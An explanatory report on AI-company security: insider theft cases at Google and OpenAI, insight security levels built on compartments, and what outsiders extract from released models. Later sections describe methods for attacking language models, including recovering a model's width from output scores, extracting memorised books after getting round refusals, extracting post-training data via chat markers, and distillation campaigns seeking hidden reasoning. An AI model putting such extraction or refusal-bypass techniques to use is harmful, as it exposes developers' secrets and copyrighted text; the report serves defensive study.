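Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). He had taken more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers.

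According to a 2024 indictment, Ding copied text from internal files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. This helped him avoid immediate detection. He began in May 2022 and continued for about a year. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a Chinese company that proposed to train large AI models. Prosecutors said documents indicated plans to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform for China (Business Today, 2026).

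Google became suspicious in December 2023, after Ding uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. He resigned later that month. Google then learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It searched its network logs and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before.

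In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the Chinese government, or that Ding intended to give it the secrets.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Chhabria also fined Ding $2,500 according to Miller, or $25,000 according to Business Today.

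Much of what Ding took concerned chips and computing systems, so only part of it fits the definition of algorithmic insights. The case is better evidence of how a trusted employee can get documents out. At 500 words a page, 2,000 pages contain a million words, which would take 111 hours to read aloud, so Ding needed the files themselves. Uploading them left records.

Photographing a screen leaves fewer traces on a company's network than uploading files, and software that looks for suspicious uploads would not detect it. In a separate case, the US Department of Justice alleges that Samaneh Ghandali took about 24 photographs of a co-defendant's work screen the night before the two travelled to Iran in December 2023. The photographs allegedly showed another company's trade secrets.

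### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI employees found a thumb-sized audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into the television about two days earlier. Staff often used the room to discuss confidential research and product plans, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, and he has pleaded not guilty.

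Prosecutors allege that Alfozan used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and the places where executives met. They also say someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask about building, hiding and remotely accessing a recorder. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) lists requests to make the device start recording when people spoke and to encrypt its memory card. Prosecutors say Alfozan entered the room on 5 October and looked behind the television. Security staff opened a bag he had left in another room that day and found a similar device.

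The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) identifies the recorder as a Seeed Studio XIAO ESP32-S3, a small circuit board that hobbyists can buy. An attack like this depends much more on access to the room than on money.

OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That list does not include conversations in the room, which a recorder would capture.

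Prosecutors broadened their allegations in November, saying they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. They said dozens were recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations throughout September, many about "what may be trade secrets". Prosecutors alleged that he kept AI-generated transcripts, renamed recordings to describe their content and uploaded some to Dropbox, while communicating frequently with people affiliated with the Saudi government. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer said he had no special or covert ties to its government.

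If the prosecutors are right about the dates, the recorder behind the television can't have made most of the recordings, because it was there for only the last few days of September. OpenAI found that device quickly but would have missed several weeks of earlier recording.

The public evidence of espionage is much weaker than the evidence of recording. In the week before a bail hearing on 24 November, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. At the hearing, they said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices and found trade secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond, with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew.

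Prosecutors have since asked a judge to return Alfozan to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, although his lawyers plan to seek a delay. He faces up to five years in prison.

### What the known cases can show

Companies don't always announce thefts. In early 2023 a hacker entered an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed new technology, and stole details about the design of the company's AI. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the intrusion only in July 2024, when the *New York Times* reported it.

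Known cases show which attacks are possible, but not how common they are, because nobody knows what share of thefts companies discover. Two discovered thefts would suggest about four in total if companies discover half of them, but about 100 if they discover one in 50.

The cases that reach court are also unrepresentative. Ding's uploads left entries in Google's logs, and whoever planted the recorder at OpenAI had to leave a device behind, but a researcher who describes a method over dinner leaves no such evidence. The leaks that most worried the experts are therefore among the least likely to be prosecuted, so the small number of prosecutions for them is weak evidence that they are rare.

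None of these cases shows that a competitor used the stolen know-how to train a better model. This would be hard to prove even if it happened, because the competitor might have found the method independently or learned it from a new employee.

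## Protecting algorithmic insights

Algorithmic insights leak through people as well as files, so protecting them affects how researchers work, talk and travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each meant to defend against the attacker class of the same number.

The levels describe what a company would probably have to do if it wanted to protect a particular insight from a particular class of attacker. They don't specify which insights a company should keep secret or which measures it should introduce first.

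The levels are also cumulative. ISL3 includes everything in ISL1 and ISL2, plus the measures that protect weights at WSL3. Those weight measures alone take a lot of work. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for weights and allows 6 to 12 months to introduce them. A company can still choose different levels for its weights and its insights. If it thinks attackers are more likely to go after its weights, it might choose WSL4 for them and only ISL2 for its insights.

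| Level | Attackers it should stop | New measures | How the company divides its insights | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | 4 | It doesn't | Almost none |
| ISL2 | Individual professional hackers (OC2) | 18 | Managers share sensitive work only with people who need it | Slight |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | 37 | Named compartments with access lists | Noticeable |
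| ISL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups (OC4) | 39 | A separate set of encryption keys for each compartment | Severe |
| ISL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 10 | Separate staff, buildings and suppliers | Security comes before convenience, without exceptions |

The third column counts the measures in the study's main tables, excluding those carried over from weights. The number of measures is a poor guide to the burden. ISL5 adds only ten, but one of them is housing researchers on site.

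The biggest difference between protecting algorithmic insights and protecting weights is the use of compartments. At WSL2, a company keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops. It can't do that with ideas its researchers have to discuss, so it limits who knows each one.

### Levels 1 and 2: basic security and need-to-know

At ISL1, a company keeps its internal test models off the public internet and turns off macros, the small programs inside office documents that often carry malware. It also monitors its main devices and networks for signs of intrusion. Researchers would hardly notice these measures. But anyone who can log in can read every insight, so one stolen password may expose them all.

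At ISL2, the company fixes the weaknesses that opportunistic hackers look for. It encrypts every laptop that holds insights, manages phones centrally so that it can wipe a lost one, and approves browser extensions before staff install them. It trains researchers to recognise people who are trying to get secrets out of them. When someone leaves, it cuts off their access, collects their devices and reminds them what they must keep confidential.

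Managers also begin to share sensitive work only with people who need it, relying on judgement and habit rather than a formal system.

Suppose a developer finds that changing three lines of its training program cuts the compute needed for a run by 10 per cent. At ISL2, 40 people know about the change: the 6 researchers who found it, 10 engineers who maintain the training program, 14 operators who keep the runs going, and 10 managers and researchers on related projects. The lines are in the team's repository, in documents and chats, and on some of the 40 laptops. A hacker who steals an account from an unrelated team can't read them, but a criminal gang that targets one of the 40 probably can. Any of the 40 could also copy the lines onto a USB stick or describe them to a friend.

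### Level 3: named compartments

At ISL3, need-to-know becomes a formal system. The company documents its compartments and gives each a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents. Each compartment has a list of members, who sign a confidentiality agreement specific to it. The login system enforces the list, so taking someone off it ends their access to every connected system at once. Monitoring software records transfers between compartments and raises an alert when, for example, someone repeatedly copies material from several of them into one place.

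Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each company decide where to draw the boundaries. A company might separate new architectures from data processing, or research prototypes from the code that runs its products. It might also isolate methods that apply mainly to dangerous capabilities.

Other measures make files harder to take. Researchers use only company devices, can't plug in USB drives and face limits on screenshots and copying text. Sensitive files carry labels that the operating system checks before it lets a program save them elsewhere. Software flags activity that is unusual for each employee, and security staff randomly check desks and devices. ISL3 is demanding, but defence contractors already work under similar rules.

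The three-line change would be much better protected if the build system added it only when a job starts and removed it afterwards. The 14 operators could then run the training program without seeing the new lines. The 10 people on related projects would get a summary. That would leave 16 people who know the change and perhaps 4 administrators who could open the files, or 20 in all. The lines are in one labelled repository and on a few company machines. State hackers who take over an administrator's account could still read them, and a spy outside the building might pick up a conversation.

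According to the study, ISL3 should stop most insiders. This is plausible for a long pipeline, but much less so for three lines that any of the 16 people with access could repeat in conversation. The compartment also protects less if the company creates it after telling all 40 people, because the other 24 still know the secret.

### What compartments do to the odds of a leak

Compartments are more effective when a recipe has several parts. Suppose 200 people work on a four-part recipe, the company is 98 per cent confident that each person won't leak, and anyone who does leak reveals everything they know.

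| Arrangement | People who know the whole recipe | Chance that something leaks | Chance that all four parts leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compartments | 200 | 98% | 98% |
| Four compartments of 45, plus 20 people with access to all four | 20 | 98% | 42% |
| Four compartments of 50, with no overlap | 0 | 98% | 16% |

With no overlap, all four parts leak only if every compartment has at least one leaker, which has a probability of (1 − 0.98⁵⁰)⁴. Like Nevo's formula, this treats each person's honesty as independent. It also counts four unrelated leaks as a full loss, although they might go to four different rivals. A spy agency that tried to recruit one person in each compartment would be more likely to get all four parts than the formula implies.

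Compartments therefore reduce the amount of information leaked but not the number of leaks. In the second arrangement, the 20 people with full access create a 33 per cent risk by themselves, which is most of the total. A company gains little from having many compartments if it lets every senior researcher into all of them.

### Level 4: separate keys

At ISL3, an intruder with enough privileges could ignore the boundaries between compartments. At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so someone who controls every server in one compartment still can't read another. The operating system also tracks copies, so if a researcher pastes a paragraph from a protected document into a new one, the new document inherits the restrictions. Independent testers try to break through each boundary.

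Daily work changes much more at this level. Teams handle the most sensitive insights on networks with no physical connection to the internet, and some files can be opened only with two people present. Researchers leave their phones outside, may have their bags searched on the way out, and discuss the most secret work in soundproof rooms. The company reviews their papers and social media posts, must approve their foreign travel, and asks about relationships that could expose them to pressure. They can work remotely only from a few approved offices. People in powerful roles must take holidays, partly because a stand-in might notice something wrong.

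ISL4 also includes canary traps, in which each person gets a slightly different version of a secret, so that a copy found at a competitor can be traced to whoever leaked it. Four details with two harmless alternatives each are enough to give 16 people unique versions of a document, since 2⁴ is 16. The trap fails if the leaker explains the idea in their own words.

The four administrators lose their access to the three-line change, but 16 people still know it. The lines are kept on an isolated network and protected by the compartment's own keys. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that even an employee planted by a foreign government could reach only one group of insights, though this helps little if that is the group the government wants. A top-priority state operation might also tamper with equipment that several compartments buy from the same supplier.

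### Level 5: separate staff, buildings and suppliers

At ISL5, each person in the most sensitive compartments belongs to only one compartment. Moving to another requires a formal review and perhaps a cooling-off period. The compartments use different suppliers, so that one compromised vendor doesn't expose them all. Data moves between them only on physical media, with two people present.

The buildings meet the standards that US intelligence agencies set for rooms holding their most secret material. Staff need government clearance or an equivalent check, and the company may have to limit access to people cleared by a single country. An AI company that recruits worldwide could then have to exclude some of the people who made the discovery. Nobody works on the insights remotely, and some staff may have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the buildings and vetting could take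 years to arrange and might need government help.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a level 5 facility that a company could build with existing technology to run finished models. The facility relies on fixed software and very limited outside connections. This could protect the methods built into a deployed model, but it would suit research poorly because researchers constantly change their software.

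Suppose the company gives the three-line change from the start only to the 6 researchers and 4 of the 10 engineers, who give up their other work to join the compartment. Ten people then know the change, and it exists only on machines in one shielded building. The building has no outside network connection, so a spy would have to break in or recruit one of the ten.

If confidence in each person stays at 98 per cent, the chance that nobody with access leaks the change is 45 per cent at ISL2, 67 per cent at ISL3, 72 per cent at ISL4 and 82 per cent at ISL5. The first formal compartment appears to bring the largest gain, though the staffing figures are invented. Better vetting could matter just as much. If it raised confidence in each of the ten people with access at ISL5 to 99.5 per cent, the chance of keeping the secret would be 95 per cent.

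### AI assistants that search across the company

An AI assistant that uses company documents to answer questions needs permission to read them. If it can read documents that the person asking cannot, that person can use it to get around the access list. In the example with four compartments, an assistant that searched all of them would let any of the 200 staff get the whole recipe by asking for it.

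How a company can prevent this depends on how the assistant gets its information. Some assistants look up documents when someone asks a question. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) warns that a system that indexes documents at several classification levels can cause security incidents if its searches don't enforce the access rules. A company can avoid this by running each search with the permissions of the person asking, as long as the documents are labeled correctly.

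The problem is harder if the company has trained a model on its internal files, because the model may have learned the secrets themselves, leaving no document to withhold. Fortune (2026) notes that the right prompts could extract from such a model any confidential file in its training data, and that this would be especially dangerous for intelligence agencies, which rely on need-to-know. Taking an employee off an access list wouldn't change what they could get from the model. A company could train a separate model for each compartment, but that would cost more, and each model would have less information to draw on.

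The study's measures cover only part of this. ISL2 requires companies to review any use of sensitive insights as training data and to keep the resulting model inside the same security boundary. If that boundary is the whole company, the model can still reveal one team's secrets to another. ISL4 bans coding assistants that send data to outside vendors, but frontier developers often use their own models as assistants, which the ban does not cover. ISL4's separate keys would be a better defence, provided that nobody gives one assistant the keys to several compartments.

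AI agents are easier to compartmentalize than people in one respect. A company can start a fresh copy of an agent in each compartment and delete its notes afterwards, whereas a researcher who changes teams remembers the old team's work.

### What compartments cost researchers

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the burden of secrecy with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who selects training data. To decide which data to collect next, she needs to know how another team's secret recipe depends on the mix of data.

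| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | She messages a colleague and reads the full recipe |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | The compartment's owner approves the transfer, a member writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the system logs it |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark identifying her copy, and any notes she bases on it inherit its restrictions |
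| ISL5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so administrators pass on her request. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff hand it over on removable media |

The study has no estimate of how long any of this would take. If 200 researchers each ask one such question a month, and each answer takes half a day of a colleague's time at ISL3, answers take 100 working days a month, equivalent to five full-time staff. If three people each spend a day on an answer at ISL5, the total is 600 days, or 30 staff. Researchers could lose more time waiting than their colleagues spend writing the summaries. Dr Chen might also ask the wrong question, since she doesn't know what the recipe contains.

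Compartmentalizing research can also lead teams to repeat each other's mistakes. If a company hides one team's list of failed experiments from another team, the second team could waste as much time as a rival would save by stealing the list.

The experts disagreed most about measures like these. They largely agreed that strong security is necessary against the most capable attackers and would be expensive, but disagreed about whether a particular company's insights justified the disruption. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity also doubted that physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded buildings, were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community thought they were essential against states. The intelligence specialists know more about how such spying works, but they aren't necessarily better judges of what an AI company can afford.

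There was much less argument about the basics. The experts agreed that compartments were fundamental, and broadly on what belongs in ISL1 and ISL2.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and pioneered or refined the use of compartments, offers some evidence on how well they work. The project still led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to Aftergood (2014), who cites its declassified official history. An investigation isn't proof of a leak, and a high number may partly reflect vigilance. But Ord (2022), in a study of the wartime bomb programmes, describes Soviet spying on the American and British ones as a dramatic success, so strict secrecy didn't keep a determined state out. The project still built a bomb, so ambitious research is possible with compartments, though nobody can know how much faster it would have gone without them.

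### How well supported the levels are

The levels rest on expert judgement. The experts who rated the attacks also rated how well the proposed defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to calculate "gap scores", which showed where a proposed level looked too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and later sought comments on a draft from people including attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

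This is a reasonable way to draw up a first version, but the study doesn't report testing any of the levels at a working company. Only one of the experts was an AI researcher. That hardly matters for disk encryption, which works much the same way everywhere, but it matters more for ISL4 and ISL5, where the main uncertainty is whether researchers could still do their jobs. The workshop took place in May 2025, before AI agents wrote most of the leading developers' code, so the measures for AI assistants may be the first to need revision.

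Some details are inconsistent. The main text puts compartment access lists at ISL2, but two appendices put them at ISL3. Confidentiality agreements that cover insights appear under ISL1 in an appendix but not in the main table. The researchers say the levels are not a compliance checklist, and an auditor who used them as one would soon run into these inconsistencies.

Leading companies still have work to do to reach even the middle of the scale. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3 for their weights, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). A company below WSL3 can't have reached ISL3, however good its compartments are. In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who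 has studied both companies, said they would need to isolate systems and restrict employees' access to sensitive information, which could also slow model development.

AI companies seem to compartmentalize information fairly loosely. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. He also hears gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and researchers occasionally tell him things that sound like important secrets. His estimate concerns information that would help make AI safe, so training recipes may be better protected. Still, he is a researcher outside the industry and hears this much without trying to steal anything, so a spy would probably hear more.

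## What outsiders can learn from a released model

Compartments help keep know-how inside a company, but the company also wants to sell access to its models. Customers can ask a model as many questions as they can pay for, and its answers carry information about how the developer built it. Researchers have shown that outsiders can recover some facts about the architecture, some passages of training data and some of the model's abilities. There is much less evidence about whether outsiders can recover the method behind a new ability, though methods would be the most useful to a rival planning its own models.

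### Measuring a network from outside

A language model chooses its next token in two stages. Most of the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the network's width. The final layer then uses those numbers to give every token in the vocabulary a score. A model with a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 50,000 therefore calculates 50,000 scores from only 2,048 numbers.

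The lists of scores can vary in only h independent directions, where h is the width of the network, no matter how many prompts a customer tries. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this fact in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to measure the width of commercial models. They collected scores for more and more prompts until the number of independent directions stopped rising. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model they used as a test, the number stopped at 2,048, the correct width.

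Commercial services didn't show customers the model's score for every token, but some showed the highest few and let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used these features to reconstruct the rest. With OpenAI's permission, they found the widths of two older models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), for $1 and $2. Recovering their entire final layers cost $4 and $12, although the recovered weights are scrambled in a way the method can't undo. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those two widths and asked the researchers not to publish them.

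The final layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, which has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, it contains 131 million weights, about 2 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach deeper layers and no immediate practical use for the one they had recovered. But the width gives a clue to the model's total size, which many developers keep secret.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Such changes usually have drawbacks for customers. Programmers use score adjustments to control a model's output, for example, and adding random noise to the scores makes them less useful. A developer can also pad the final layer with dummy dimensions so the network looks wider than it is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that even without access to scores, outsiders may be able to infer part of an architecture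 from benchmark results and response times.

### Recovering training data

Models memorise some of the text they learn from. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue exactly, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers used a known technique to get round their refusals. The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, which a model is extremely unlikely to produce by chance. These are their results for the first Harry Potter novel:

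| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of asking for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a fair ranking. Claude produced nearly all of four books, two of them still in copyright, but most of the other attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after the models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

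Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that customers could get much more text out of a model by fine-tuning it first. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of other books. The models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 per cent of some books, by the researchers' measure, including single passages of more than 460 words.

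The long passages are good evidence of memorisation, but the percentages are not. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, points out that the percentages count any match of five consecutive words, whereas researchers normally require about 37. The models also had 100 attempts at each passage, and the summaries may have contained some of the wording. Unmodified GPT-4o matched only 7 per cent of the average book, so the summaries probably don't explain all the matches.

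But Liu and colleagues' breakdown supports Cooper's main objection. When they tested models on authors other than the one used for fine-tuning, matches covered 48.5 per cent of the average book, but only 5.6 per cent of the matched words, or under 3 per cent of the text, were in passages of more than 50 words. *Coraline* was an exception, at 69 per cent for GPT-4o.

These findings matter more to copyright lawyers than to rival developers, because rivals can buy the novels. A rival would rather have the examples that a company wrote or commissioned for post-training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) recovered such examples from open-weight models by supplying only the markers that normally introduce a user's message. The models then generated both a question and an answer.

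OLMo 2's developer publishes the model's training data, so the researchers could compare the model's output with the real examples. They found many close matches that differed only in details, such as the numbers in a multiple-choice question. They estimated that a search for similar wording would have found at most a tenth of these matches. They also trained a base model on recovered data, and it reached a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

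Customers of closed models don't normally control those markers, so the technique doesn't transfer directly to them. But a company that publishes its model's weights may also be giving away much of its post-training data.

### What distillation copies

In distillation, a developer chooses some tasks, collects answers from a stronger model (the teacher) and trains its own model (the student) to give similar ones. This doesn't depend on memorised text. The teacher can also grade the student's work or write new tasks for reinforcement learning. Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but outsiders can do it too. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes cheap imitations of OpenAI and Cohere models that convert text into numbers for search.

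The student improves at tasks like those in the collected answers. Its developer doesn't get the teacher's weights or architecture, or learn how the teacher acquired its abilities. The developer also still needs a capable base model and the chips to train it. The student is likely to be worse than the teacher overall. Asia Times reported that the White House, in a memo condemning the practice, accepted that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The student also may not acquire the teacher's safeguards, since a distiller has little reason to collect refusals.

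A student model that learns from a teacher model's answers may pick up some of the teacher's training data along with its abilities. Barbero and colleagues argue that if the teacher repeats examples from its own training, the student is partly training on the same data.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, mainly on coding and the use of software tools, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

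Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses, payment methods and other data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Sixteen million exchanges is a lot of post-training data, about 17 times the 939,000 examples used in the first stage of OLMo 2's post-training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are only about a sixth of the OLMo 2 figure, so that campaign alone probably doesn't explain much of DeepSeek's success.

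OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to members of Congress the same month, according to Defense One (2026). On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued the White House memo. He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, but named no companies. He promised to share information with American developers and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable.

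In September, three US security agencies named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They described distillation as the core of these companies' AI development and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters story, reports that at a July meeting Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the White House memo as an escalation of American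 technology controls.

The officials are right that distillation is common, and it isn't illegal in itself. The stronger complaint is about fake accounts and broken contracts, since OpenAI's terms generally bar customers from using its models' output to build competing models.

### How much rivals owe to distillation

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. It found universities and companies using American models to create training data for Alibaba's Qwen and other systems. This is the best evidence of distillation that doesn't come from the American companies or their government. It shows that the practice is widespread, but not how much it improved any particular model.

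Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues for sanctions against the distillers, but accepts that the public record didn't show how central distillation was to any one developer. The September advisory offered an answer, which the agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Neither was available before August 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. This part of the advisory therefore can't be entirely correct, though the agencies may have good evidence that they can't publish.

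By October Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). IBTimes UK relayed a report, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Nobody had independently published account records or training data that would show whether these claims were true.

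In *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, Stan (2026) reports that founder Zhang Yiming barred ByteDance's researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. This suggests ByteDance thought distillation would help, but doesn't show by how much.

The obvious test would be to train the same student model twice, once with the collected answers and once without, and compare the results. Only the accused companies have everything needed to run this test on their own models.

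### Defences and their costs to users

A provider can keep a reasoning model's written reasoning on its servers and show customers only the answer or a short summary, so a distiller gets the answer without most of the reasoning. Distillers have tried to get the reasoning anyway. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot.

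According to early figures in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, new protections around Claude's reasoning cut the data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. Removing 99 per cent of the 16 million exchanges reported in February would leave 160,000, slightly more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Distillers can also switch to another provider. IBTimes UK reported claims that Anthropic's restrictions had driven Chinese developers towards OpenAI.

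Hiding the reasoning makes a model less useful to honest customers. A programmer can't see where the model went wrong, and an outside safety researcher can't check whether it considered doing something harmful. Some customers will also trigger the protections by accident. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives Anthropic's false positive rate as less than 0.1 per cent. If that rate applied to individual requests, a service with 100 million honest requests a day could wrongly flag up to 100,000 of them.

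Usage limits don't work well against campaigns spread across thousands of accounts. The campaigns Anthropic described averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could reach in a few months. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also block many paying customers.

Identity checks make new accounts harder to obtain. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters had often exploited these types of account. The checks inconvenience students and small companies, while a reseller may still be able to use accounts that real people opened.

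Providers can also monitor customers' requests for suspicious patterns, such as coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on a request for careful data analysis. Any one of those requests would look innocent. Resellers make the patterns harder to spot by mixing distillation with ordinary traffic. Providers would spot more campaigns if they pooled their evidence, but Just Security notes that uncertainty about antitrust law has limited what American companies share.

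The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, to make the data less valuable. This seems the hardest defence to justify. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it, which could be dangerous if the question was about medicine. Distillers also already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, according to the same advisory.

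A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. For example, a provider might secretly divide the vocabulary in half at each step and nudge the model to choose from the favoured half 55 per cent of the time. In 20 words, that produces one extra favoured word on average, which could easily be chance. In 10,000 words it produces 500 extra, ten standard deviations more than chance would predict. A student model trained on enough of this text might pick up a faint version of the pattern, giving the provider evidence of copying. But a watermark doesn't prevent copying, and a distiller can weaken it by having another model rephrase the answers. Watermarking also slightly restricts the model's wording for all other users.

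### Which secrets survive a release

Most algorithmic insights fall between the idea of a reasoning model, which any customer can notice, and a training trick that leaves no visible sign.

| Insight | What release gives away | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of ability, such as reasoning before answering | That it is possible, and roughly how it looks | The rewards, training tasks and settings |
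| Better performance at a particular skill | Answers that a rival can train on | How the developer produced the improvement |
| Post-training examples | Probably little from a closed model, but much more from open weights | The complete dataset and the grading rules |
| The mixture of training data | Signs that the model learned from certain texts | The proportions and the filtering rules |
| A cheaper way to run models | Lower prices or faster answers | How the developer achieved them |
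| A subtle training trick | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

When users can see an ability, internal secrecy mainly extends the developer's lead by the time before release. Suppose a developer uses a new method privately for six months, and a rival needs four months to imitate the ability once it sees the product. The developer's lead is ten months. If the method had leaked on the first day, the lead would have been four months at most, so secrecy added at least six. Hiding the model's reasoning after release could extend the lead further by slowing imitation.

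That extension may be short. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and hid the raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later and published an account of how it had trained the model. The US agencies allege that DeepSeek used American models' output to train R1. But DeepSeek also had capable researchers and knew from OpenAI's release that the approach worked. Public evidence doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

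A training trick that leaves no visible sign in a model can stay secret long after the model's release. If the trick halves the cost of a training run, customers may see only a slightly better or cheaper model, which could have many other explanations. A rival would have to discover the trick independently or get it from someone inside the company, so the company can still protect it by limiting which employees know about it.

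## Computing power: theft, unauthorised use and sabotage

Unlike code, data and training methods, compute is physical and can't be copied. A chip can do only a limited number of calculations an hour, so its owner permanently loses any computing time an intruder uses.

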